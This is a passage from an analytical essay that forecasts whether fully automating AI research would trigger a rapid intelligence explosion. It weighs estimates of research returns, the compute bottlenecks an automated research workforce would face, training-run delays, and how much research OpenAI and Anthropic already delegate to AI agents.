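| Fourth doubling | 14.6 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| First ten doublings together | About 27 years | 5 years | About 26 months |

At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. At r = 1.5, each takes about 79% as long as the last, so even an endless series of doublings would take only about 29 months. The doublings couldn't actually continue forever, because hardware limits what software can do. No program can make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist, so r must fall as software approaches those limits.

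The formula also assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done in a month. They probably wouldn't, since some would duplicate each other's work and all of them would share the same chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, assumes that doubling the AI workforce makes research only about 23% faster. With that assumption and r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last, and the endless series of doublings takes seven and a half years instead of 29 months. Progress still speeds up only if r is greater than 1, but it may speed up very gradually.

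These models mostly count researchers and take little account of their intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the result an efficiency explosion and treats it as a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. The lower bound would hold if extra intelligence added to the gains from extra copies. But Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, so measuring progress by intelligence could give a lower r.

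### Estimates of r

Ideas do get harder to find, as critics of the argument often say. In farming, drug development and computer hardware, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more research. But r already accounts for how quickly this difficulty grows, and it can stay above 1 even as ideas get much harder to find.

Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the cost of computing power has halved about seven times for every doubling of cumulative research spending on chips, though they suspect this is somewhat too high. Chips still didn't set off an explosion, because better chips did only a little of the work of designing the next ones. Engineers did most of it, and their number couldn't double every time chip performance did.

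Aschenbrenner accepted that ideas get harder to find, but he roughly estimated that algorithms had become about 100 times as efficient in four years, while research effort at a leading company had grown perhaps tenfold. Efficiency therefore doubled about twice for each doubling of research effort, which gives an r of about 2.

Eth and Davidson looked for better data and took most of their figures from Epoch AI, which estimated r for several kinds of software and summarized the work in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* The most relevant figures are for image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI estimated the growth in research effort by counting the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Comparing the two gave an r of about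 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4.

Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. These estimates are less relevant to today's AI because most of this software doesn't use deep learning, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much data a system needs rather than how much computing power.

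Eth and Davidson then adjusted for two kinds of progress the data leave out. Developers also improve models after the main training run, and some advances let AI do new things rather than old things more efficiently. Either could plausibly double r, so their best guess was between about 1 and 4. But researchers made this progress with computing power that grew every year, and a software-only acceleration would not have that growth. To account for fixed hardware, they lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2. They gave a 30–60% chance that full automation would set off an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but said they were hesitant to give a number.

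Later in 2025, Forethought made similar adjustments one at a time, starting from the same figure for image recognition.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Up, because better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Up, for improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Down, because computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
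| Down, because researchers get no new, larger scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Down, because software will have used up easier improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the first only because large guesses in opposite directions nearly cancel out. Forethought's range is 0.4 to 3.6, and it gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first.

Ho and Whitfill made new estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty was large and r could easily be below 1. They also doubted their data, partly because counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other areas, such as residual connections, which came from work on images. Including universities in the count might raise r, because research effort there has probably grown more slowly than at AI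 companies.

Chan and colleagues calculate from these estimates that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress. But Ho and Whitfill also show that a simple correction for limited computing power cuts their estimates of r by about two-thirds, putting them all below 1. Whether that correction is right depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a lack of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as a separate condition for an explosion.

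Newer evidence on the speed of software progress has moved estimates of r in both directions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes a guess that the computing power needed to reach a given ability now falls about tenfold a year. Earlier work on language models assumed threefold. Tenfold is about twice as many doublings as threefold, so this change alone would roughly double estimates of r that used the lower figure. But much of the measured progress may have come from using a few old ideas at larger scales, where they work better. In that case, researchers' new ideas contributed less to the progress, and r would be lower.

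The Epoch AI article describes an explosion as still possible, but less likely than its writer previously thought. It puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement in one year, which Aschenbrenner predicted, at roughly 15%.

r is close enough to 1 that nobody can be confident whether it is above or below 1. The estimates also aren't very independent, because most start from the same few measurements. Better records from AI companies would help, particularly of how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labor.

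Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop as it works now, with people still doing much of the research. They calculated that progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall score for AI models, made AI research at least 15% more productive. The speed-ups that engineers report suggest the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. So the loop exists but seems too weak to sustain its own acceleration. They stress that the calculation is rough, and they see signs that the effect is getting stronger.

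### Why a fizzle could still be fast

If r is below 1, progress slows down after full automation, but it could start from a very high speed. Aschenbrenner compared this to a country that raised its spending on science from 1% to 20% of national income. Growth could be much faster for decades before returning to its old rate.

Eth and Davidson work out an extreme case in which software doubles in three days when AI first takes over the research, and r is 0.9. The first year would bring about five years of progress at today's rate, the second about a year and a half, and the third about one year. This counts as a fizzle in the model, but people living through the first year would probably call it a rapid takeoff.

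The pace of a takeoff therefore depends heavily on how much software progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research. To estimate this, Forethought imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies the labor by 900. Estimates based on a small survey of researchers, a simple economic model and other methods were mostly that software would improve 10 to 28 times as fast. Forethought settled on a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have found many of the easier improvements.

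Combining the initial jump with r, Forethought gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, and ChatGPT. With Forethought's median figures, each doubling at first takes about 97% as long as the last, so nearly all the acceleration comes from the initial jump. In this central case, how much faster research goes in the first few weeks matters more than the much-debated question of whether r is above 1.

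Advances outside software could also speed up AI progress. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a loop in which research in one field helps other fields, and a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work elsewhere led to explosive growth within six years. That is much slower than Aschenbrenner's single year, but it suggests that a weak software loop wouldn't have to end the acceleration for good.

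### From better AI research to general ability

The argument's last step is that AI would then gain the abilities it lacked when it took over AI research. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2025) opens by quoting Aschenbrenner's claim that automating AI research is "enough", because the automated engineers would solve whatever still prevented the automation of everything else. He thought robotics, for example, was mainly a problem of finding better learning algorithms, which is the kind of problem automated AI researchers would be good at.

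Automating AI research might quickly improve some AI abilities but probably not others. A method that let AI learn from fewer examples would probably help with almost everything, while faster training code would help much less with, say, negotiating a contract. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI gets rapidly better at AI research without getting much better at most other useful work. Chan and colleagues suggest this might happen because an AI agent can quickly test a change to a training program, but in fields such as biology it may have to wait for slow, expensive or noisy results. However, faster training would free up computing power that a company could use to work on the missing abilities, so AI seems unlikely to improve only at AI research.

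Automated AI research would be important simply because companies could copy the researchers and get much more research done, even if the other steps in the argument didn't hold. Millions of AI chemists would be a huge event for the same reason, but they would probably do little to change when AGI arrives.

Automated AI research is pivotal for forecasters only if three further things are true. First, AI must be able to do the research before it is general, because otherwise forecasters could use a forecast of AGI instead. Second, better AI must speed up further AI progress, which distinguishes AI research from fields such as chemistry. Third, the gains must spread to other abilities, because otherwise forecasters who knew when AI research would speed up would still know little about when AI could do everything else.

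None of this requires r to be above 1. Suppose AI takes over AI research when it is still five years of ordinary progress away from general ability. A burst that fits five years of progress into one would close that gap, even if progress slowed afterwards. So someone who expects progress to slow after an initial burst can still think automated AI research is the right event to watch, provided the burst is large enough. Its size depends a great deal on how much the automated researchers could do with the chips they had.

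## Would a shortage of computing power stop the acceleration?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests run on chips. A company that suddenly had a hundred million automated researchers would own no more chips than before, and it would need some of them to run the researchers. If the researchers could find better algorithms mostly by thinking, progress would speed up enormously. If every advance took a large experiment, most of the researchers would spend their time waiting for results, and automating AI research might not set off a rapid takeoff.

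Experiments use a lot of chips now. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. But OpenAI had a limited number of human researchers. With better researchers, and a thousand times as many, it might have managed with far fewer or smaller experiments.

### Why more researchers might not help much

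Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that computing power would be a bottleneck. They think research effort and experiments are complements, so each adds less and less without more of the other. If so, a software-only acceleration would last only until researchers ran short of experiments. Continuing it would then require the physical work of getting more chips.

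How soon that would happen depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The scarcer input eventually limits output, however much there is of the other, if the elasticity is below 1 but not if it is 1 or more. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they used as an example the economists Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing. With that figure, they wrote, a software-only acceleration would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

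Economists have a standard formula for this. Let L be research labor, K the computing power for experiments, Y the pace of research and σ the elasticity. If labor and computing power have equal weight, then

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Suppose K and L both start at 1, so Y is also 1. Then AI raises L to 100, K stays the same, and σ is 0.7:

1. ρ is 1 − 1/0.7, or about −0.43.
2. 100 to the power −0.43 is about 0.14.
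3. The average of 1 (for computing power) and 0.14 (for labor) is 0.57.
4. 0.57 to the power 1/−0.43 is about 3.7.

A hundred times the labor therefore makes research only 3.7 times as fast. With unlimited labor, the 0.14 shrinks to zero and research becomes about 5 times as fast. The next table gives the pace of research for other elasticities, with the same chips.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labor |
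|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |

These are limits on the speed of research. Erdil and Barnett's tenfold limit is on the total improvement before the acceleration ends, and they don't explain how they got from one to the other. One way to connect them is through r, the previous section's measure of the returns to research. The usual condition for acceleration is that r is above 1, which assumes that 1% more labor produces 1% more research. At an elasticity of 0.7, the first 1% of extra labor produces only 0.5% more research, so r has to be above 2. Once labor has grown tenfold, another 1% adds only 0.27%, and r has to be above 3.7. Even with an r of 3, which would be high, the acceleration would end before a tenfold improvement.

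The equal weights are a convenient assumption. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI spends about two-thirds of its research budget on computing power and the rest on researchers. With those shares as the weights, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.7 falls from 5 to about 2.6. Even at an elasticity of 1, where there is no ceiling, a hundred times the labor makes research only 4.6 times as fast, and r has to be above 3 for progress to keep accelerating. This is why their correction for limited computing power put all their estimates of r below the threshold.

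Erdil and Barnett also point out that AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress of any software field they looked at, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments help, but they acknowledge that it leaves open whether extra researchers could make up for a lack of them. They call their evidence low-quality but still think a software-only explosion is unlikely, because elsewhere in the economy more of one input often can't make up for a shortage of another.

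### Getting more out of the same chips

Automated researchers could waste fewer experiments. Suppose a company has enough computing power to run 100 medium-sized experiments a month. Bugs spoil 20 of them, and another 60 test ideas that a better researcher would have rejected as hopeless, so the company learns something from only 20. Automated researchers could spend the equivalent of months of human work checking every line of code and debating every proposal. If they made all 100 experiments worthwhile, the company would learn five times as much from the same chips. It could make this gain only once, though, because there would be no wasted experiments left to eliminate.

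Smaller experiments might save much more computing power. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the full-size result, a company could run a thousand times as many tests. Researchers already do some of this. Chan and colleagues note that extrapolating from very small training runs is possible, and that more research could plausibly improve it.

Some advances, however, don't show up in small tests. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large models a great deal but small ones relatively little, so somebody who tried it only on small models might have dismissed it. Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that a key crux in the debate is whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues, whose research Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms for the main training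 run had become about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale.

If progress depends on scale in this way, a company with a fixed stock of chips would have trouble both finding the best algorithms and using them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model in which algorithms stop helping once they improve beyond a limit set by the computing power available for training. But they also suggest a more hopeful explanation for the pattern. Companies have been training larger and larger models, so they have had reason to look mainly for methods that work well in large models. A company that couldn't get more chips would look for methods that suited the chips it had, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

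Eth and Davidson argue instead that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments, each using 1% as much computing power as its largest model. If it then finds an algorithm that gets the same result with half the computing power, it can run 200 experiments on models as capable as the old test models, without any new chips.

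Whether this helps depends on which experiments the company needs. It will presumably use the new algorithm to train a better model on all its chips, and a test at 1% of that model's size will take as much computing power as before. If only tests of that size are informative, the company can still run only 100 experiments. Chan and colleagues make this point in a note, and they conclude from the limited data that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, though they think it is unclear whether experiments have to grow that way.

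### Is AI research like a factory?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which Tom Davidson describes as a rough research note, is the longest reply to Erdil and Barnett. Davidson doubts that figures from the rest of the economy are a good guide to AI research. In studies of ordinary industries, the ratio of labor to capital typically changes by a factor of about two. Automated AI research could change it by a factor of thousands, and nobody has tested the formula over nearly so wide a range.

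The studies also mostly measure short-term effects, and longer studies tend to find higher elasticities. One explanation is that a factory with too many workers for its machines needs time to reorganize so that it can make better use of the extra workers. Davidson thinks automated researchers running at very high speed could reorganize their work within days or weeks.

Another difference is that factory studies measure the number of workers but not their ability. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. That is more than the formula allows even with unlimited labor at an elasticity of 0.7, though eight guesses are weak evidence.

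Davidson also responds to the claim that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer of these experiments than before. If such experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it hasn't. This is a good argument about the world as a whole, but it is less convincing for the few leading companies. They have bought chips much faster than everyone else, so each may still be able to run as many large experiments as before.

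Davidson's most persuasive argument is that the low ceilings are hard to believe. At an elasticity of 0.7, a company could have trillions of researchers, all far more intelligent than any human, and still improve its algorithms only about five times as fast as today. Davidson finds any ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible, because such researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and find approaches that need few experiments. Only one of these methods would have to work. He admits that a skeptic could accept the low ceiling, and nobody has experience with trillions of superintelligent researchers to settle the matter.

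Davidson's own best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. He thinks the exact value makes little difference early on, but it does make some. With a thousand times the labor, research would be about 10 times as fast at 0.83 and about 32 times as fast at 1. Overall, he gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective compute by 100,000 within a year, despite the shortage of chips.

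### Attempts to measure the elasticity

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, of staff, wages, computing power and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The method relies on how companies respond to prices. When researchers' wages rise relative to the price of chips, a company trying to keep costs down will use more chips per researcher. The elasticity is the percentage by which chips per researcher rise when relative wages rise by 1%, so it is high when companies can easily replace researchers with chips.

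When they measured computing power directly, the elasticity was 2.58. At that value, a hundred times the labor would make research about 35 times as fast in the equal-weights formula. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would not speed up research unless the company could also run more large experiments.

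The answers differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while large experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If they wanted computing power itself, they were buying more of something that had become cheaper, which suggests they could use it in place of researchers. But if they wanted large experiments, they were spending more on something that had become more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

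Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for how much computing power each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company spent on training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This nearly fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that the estimate near zero "could be badly wrong" as a result. The higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. They call the results of these checks qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies a ceiling. That ceiling would be roughly 300 times today's pace, so it might not matter for a long time.

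Later work has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues cite only that one attempt to estimate this elasticity and call its findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves computing power for experiments out of its model but notes that a shortage of it could hold back AI progress.

AI companies could do much better, because they can run experiments on their own research. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much each group discovers. Cunningham and colleagues would vary the amount of labor as well, perhaps with AI in place of human researchers to save money. They also propose an even cheaper option, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If most managers said that doubling the researchers alone would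 hardly help, the elasticity would probably be low.

How companies divide their chips might also be informative. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The company presumably thought the AI labor was worth more than any other use of those chips. If companies kept moving chips from experiments to AI researchers after full automation, that would suggest extra researchers were still useful.

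### Waiting for the next model to train

Even a company with plenty of chips for experiments has to train a new model to benefit from most improvements in training. Large training runs can take three months or more. If researchers find a better method two weeks into a run, the current model will usually be trained without it, and the AI systems working on the next discovery won't benefit until another run finishes.

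Better algorithms can shorten this wait, but the shorter the training, the less the new model improves on the last one. A company whose algorithms have become three times as efficient could train a model as good as its last one in one month instead of three, or train for the full three months and get a better model. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could also keep improving an existing model with further training, though they think it is unclear how far either approach can go.

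In its second-quarter update for 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model to simulate these training runs for the leading AI system, because software improvements need a training run before they take effect. The group showed how the change affected the results for two forecasters' estimates. Takeoff became somewhat slower with both, and very fast takeoffs became less likely. One of the group's forecasters also gave a 25% chance that other steps, which researchers have to do one after another, would keep takeoff from happening in less than six months.

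Extra chips for experiments wouldn't remove this delay, so the change to the model matters even to people who think automated researchers could manage with very few experiments. The delay limits how quickly each generation of AI can help build the next, but it doesn't prevent progress from speeding up over several generations.

### What to expect after the milestone

Forethought's example from the previous section, in which AI multiplies research labor by 900, shows how strongly the pace of progress depends on the elasticity. The table uses the equal-weights formula to estimate how long it would take to make software progress that would have taken five years at the pace before automation. The estimates ignore training time and assume the pace stays constant after the initial jump.

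| Elasticity | Pace just after full automation | Time for five years of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 times | About 3 years |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | About 13 months |
| 0.83 | 10 times | About 6 months |
| 1 | 30 times | About 2 months |

At an elasticity of 0.4, full automation would be a useful boost to AI research but little more, so there would be no reason to expect general AI soon afterward. At 0.7, research would become several times as fast almost at once, but that jump would be nearly all of the possible gain. Improving the AI researchers further would hardly help, and progress would slow as ideas got harder to find, unless the company got more chips.

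At an elasticity of 0.83, the pace could still triple after the initial jump. At 1 or above, the shortage of chips would set no fixed limit, and progress could keep accelerating if r were high enough. But two months is less time than a single large training run can take now, so a forecaster who expects an elasticity of 1 should allow for a longer takeoff than the table gives.

Forethought's median estimate for the initial jump was 8 times, which matches an elasticity of about 0.8 in this formula. That seems a reasonable guess. The ceiling at 0.7 is hard to believe, and the elasticity estimates near zero and above 2 rest on poor data. Full automation would therefore probably make software progress several times as fast, but the pace might not keep rising without more chips.

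In practice, companies would keep getting more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the elasticity is below 1, this growth would matter more and more once AI had taken over the research, because labor would be plentiful and experiments scarce. Predicting when general AI would follow would then require a forecast of the chip supply as well as a date for automated research.

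## Can AI research be fully automated before AI is general?

A separate forecast of automated AI research would be redundant if AI could not do a researcher's whole job until it could do nearly every other job.

Some skeptics think AI research can't be fully automated before AI is general because the job takes too many ordinary skills, such as working with colleagues and seeing a long project through. Others think progress depends on original ideas that only a general intelligence would have. A more moderate view is that AI could take over routine research early, but the most inventive research only once it is general.

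### How many skills the job takes

Erdil and Barnett, who also argued that a chip shortage would stop a software-only acceleration, reject the idea that AI will "first automate science, then automate everything else". They think most research jobs need much more than abstract reasoning, which AI is good at.

They tested this on medical scientists, using the list of tasks in O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations. They judged that only 6 of the 14 tasks, such as writing grant applications, could be done with abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important tasks, only one could. They then had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that much of the work required physical presence or complicated computer use. An AI that could do all of it would have to operate any software, coordinate with human teams, handle equipment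 and keep a complex project going for months. They argue that by then AI would already have taken over many jobs that are more routine.

But medical scientists do so much physical work that they are a poor guide to AI researchers. The table lists some of the tasks that Erdil and Barnett thought needed more than reasoning, along with the nearest equivalent of each in AI research.

| Medical scientist | AI researcher | Does the difficulty carry over? |
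|---|---|---|
| Handling toxic materials safely | No equivalent | No |
| Preparing tissue samples | Preparing datasets | Mostly not, since software can do it |
| Using electron microscopes | Running tests on a model | Mostly not, for the same reason |
| Investigating the cause of a disease | Finding out why a training run failed | Partly |
| Planning and directing studies | Choosing and designing experiments | Yes |

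Epoch AI points out that coordinating five projects at once, in a million lines of code and with no clear criterion for success, is harder than adjusting a small language model. An AI that could coordinate such projects would probably be useful in many other office jobs.

An AI that can fully automate AI research might not be able to do other jobs straight away. People who can manage a long research project can usually also plan a wedding or run a small office, because human abilities tend to come together. AI's abilities are much more uneven, even within AI research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between August and mid-October 2026 OpenAI's coding agents succeeded without human help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that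 runs finished models for users. An AI company that trained its systems heavily on its own kind of project could end up with one that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at accounting.

It is less clear how long the gap between the two milestones would last. The AI Futures Project's test for TED-AI allows three months of preparation, and a company with an AI that could do all its research might use that time to train the AI for accountancy and all other work. Erdil and Barnett's argument therefore suggests a short gap, at least if AGI means AI that can do the computer work of people outside AI research. It gives little reason to expect that AI must be able to do physical jobs such as nursing or plumbing before it can automate AI research.

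An AI might also not need every skill a human researcher needs. Epoch AI got little help from the job database O\*NET in working out which skills matter, because its descriptions are so broad. The first task it lists for computer scientists is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". So Epoch AI made its own list, which separates parts of the work that might be automated at different times and gives extra detail on those that involve research taste. For example, it divides running experiments and models into monitoring training runs, maintaining the hardware and keeping models available to users.

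Epoch AI rated how far AI had automated each task, but it calls the ratings quite subjective. Nobody knows which tasks AI must take over before progress accelerates. Human researchers write memos to summarize their findings, for example, but AI researchers may share theirs in other ways. Future AI might even make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, in which case a list of human tasks would make full automation look harder than it is.

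AI experts used to expect their own job to be among the last that AI would automate. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The respondents expected AI to drive trucks by 2027, work in shops by 2031 and perform surgery by 2053, and to replace AI researchers later than any of these. Their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2061, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey. The wording of the questions affects the answers, and people may overestimate how hard their own work is for a machine, so these surveys are more useful as a record of what experts believed than as evidence of what will happen.

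### Whether progress needs new ideas

Another objection would hold even if AI could do everything an ordinary researcher does in a week. AGI may require an approach as different from today's language models as they are from the chess programs of the 1990s. If only a general intelligence could invent that approach, AI could not do the research that leads to AGI until it was already AGI. Automating the rest of AI research would make today's systems faster and cheaper, but it would never produce AGI on its own.

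Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, doubts that progress depends so much on invention. AI can't yet come up with radical new ideas, Clark, in *Import AI 455*, concedes, but it may not need to. He describes most progress as a repeated cycle:

1. Researchers take a system that works well.
2. They scale up some part of it, such as the amount of training data.
3. They see what breaks.
4. They find an engineering fix and scale it up again.

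Clark calls most AI research "meat and potatoes" engineering, though once in a while somebody has an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer. Researchers also spend a lot of time rerunning old experiments with different settings. Good intuition helps them pick the settings, but AI can search through settings too.

AI has become very good at this sort of work. Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up a program that trains a small language model. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged a 2.9-times speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged a 52-times speedup in April 2026. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of a research paper from its code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

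A computer can check the results of such tasks. Clark notes that this makes one of them, writing low-level code for AI chips, unusually suitable for automation. A company can let an AI try thousands of versions of a program, measure which ones run faster, and train the AI on those. The effort also has a lot of money behind it. The startup Recursive Superintelligence, for example, raised $500 million to automate AI research. But easy checking and money don't help much if the missing step is an idea that nobody knows how to test.

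Clark may also be wrong to count researchers' hours, because rare ideas could account for much of the progress even if 99% of the hours go into engineering. A field with only engineering might do well for several years on existing ideas and then slow down. Clark partly allows for this, since he expects AI without original ideas to improve itself more slowly than AI with them. He thinks AI can already automate most, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but is unsure how much of research it can automate.

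Automated researchers might not have to invent much, because the published literature contains many ideas that nobody has tried on modern hardware. An AI could take two old papers, work out how to combine their methods, and test the result. Most of these attempts would fail, but a company with a million automated researchers would have enough labor to tolerate a low success rate. It might not have the chips to run that many tests, so this reply to the objection depends on whether small or cheap experiments would be enough.

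The claim that AI can't have new ideas has also become harder to defend since Clark wrote. His best examples came from mathematics, where a team tried one of Google's Gemini models on about 700 open problems and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered mildly interesting. In October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), but the release still went far beyond Clark's examples.

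There is also some evidence from AI research itself. The Rundown AI recounts that in interviews for OpenAI's November report, researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the main training run of that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Insights about a training run fall far short of a new approach to AI, but they are the kind of contribution skeptics expected people to keep making longest. Codex helped produce them even though it is still bad at writing some ordinary code.

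Nobody knows yet whether AGI needs a new approach. If it does, automating today's research might not lead to AGI quickly. If it doesn't, this objection gives no reason to think that automated AI research and AGI will arrive at the same time.

### Routine research might be enough

Research that only applies known methods may be enough to make AI general. Suppose a company's AI is bad at designing bridges. Today, people would fix this by collecting examples of bridge designs, writing practice problems, building a program to grade the answers and training the next model on them. None of this requires a new idea. An AI that could do it all could train the next version to design bridges, then to audit accounts, then to plan clinical trials.

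On this view, the automation of routine research and of inventive research should have separate forecasts. Routine research takes a mostly fixed set of skills, which people can train into AI with current methods. Its automation could therefore come well before AGI and help bring it about. Inventive research may require an AI to master subjects that nobody prepared it for, which is close to what many people mean by general intelligence. AI that could do this would be a sign that AGI had arrived, so predicting when it will appear would add little to an AGI forecast.

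PostTrainBench, a benchmark that Clark describes, is close to a direct test of routine research. An AI agent gets a small language model that has been through only its first stage of training, and must improve the model's score on a test of, say, mathematics or medical knowledge. Skilled researchers at AI companies trained other versions of the same models for comparison. In April 2026 the best agents scored between 25% and 28%, while the researchers' versions scored 51%. At that point AI could do some of this work but was still well short of replacing the people who did it.

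Teaching AI one skill at a time has limits. Each new skill needs practice problems and a way to grade the answers, which are much easier to create for designing bridges than for running a political campaign. A person who changes jobs can learn from a few weeks of experience, without a prepared course. But the difference might matter little to a company that could train a competent AI for almost any job within a month.

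Cotra's definition of full automation may not require inventive research either, because it allows progress to slow by up to 25% without the human staff. If new approaches accounted for only a tenth of a typical year's progress, AI could meet this definition without inventing any. The slowdown might become much worse after ten years without new ideas, but the AI could have changed a great deal by then. So a forecaster who uses Cotra's definition can expect full automation before AGI even if AI can't yet do the most inventive research.

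### What AI companies have handed over so far

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of one AI agent's running time. In October, daily agent use averaged 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI.

This doesn't mean that AI did three or five times as much research as people, because an agent that spends all night on a bug it can't fix still adds at least one workday to the total. Success rates are more informative. Between March and October, the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents finished without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of this increase may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

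Agents have already replaced some human help completely. OpenAI says several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

People still make most of the decisions. OpenAI says that people set the priorities, judge the results and decide which systems to scale up. When it classified everything its agents wrote by type of task, high-level planning made up only a minimal part. This is weaker evidence, because decisions take few words, and a research director who decided everything would also write very little of a company's text. Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's planned automated researcher, unlike its present "research intern", would set its own research questions.

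Anthropic's estimate covers all of its research work, not only the tasks that people chose to delegate. It weights each task by the human working time it takes, and the share that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, and an engineer only had to decide whether to put it into use. But the problem was well defined and had an obvious test of success, and about three quarters of Anthropic's research work hadn't reached even this level of automation.

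### Research taste

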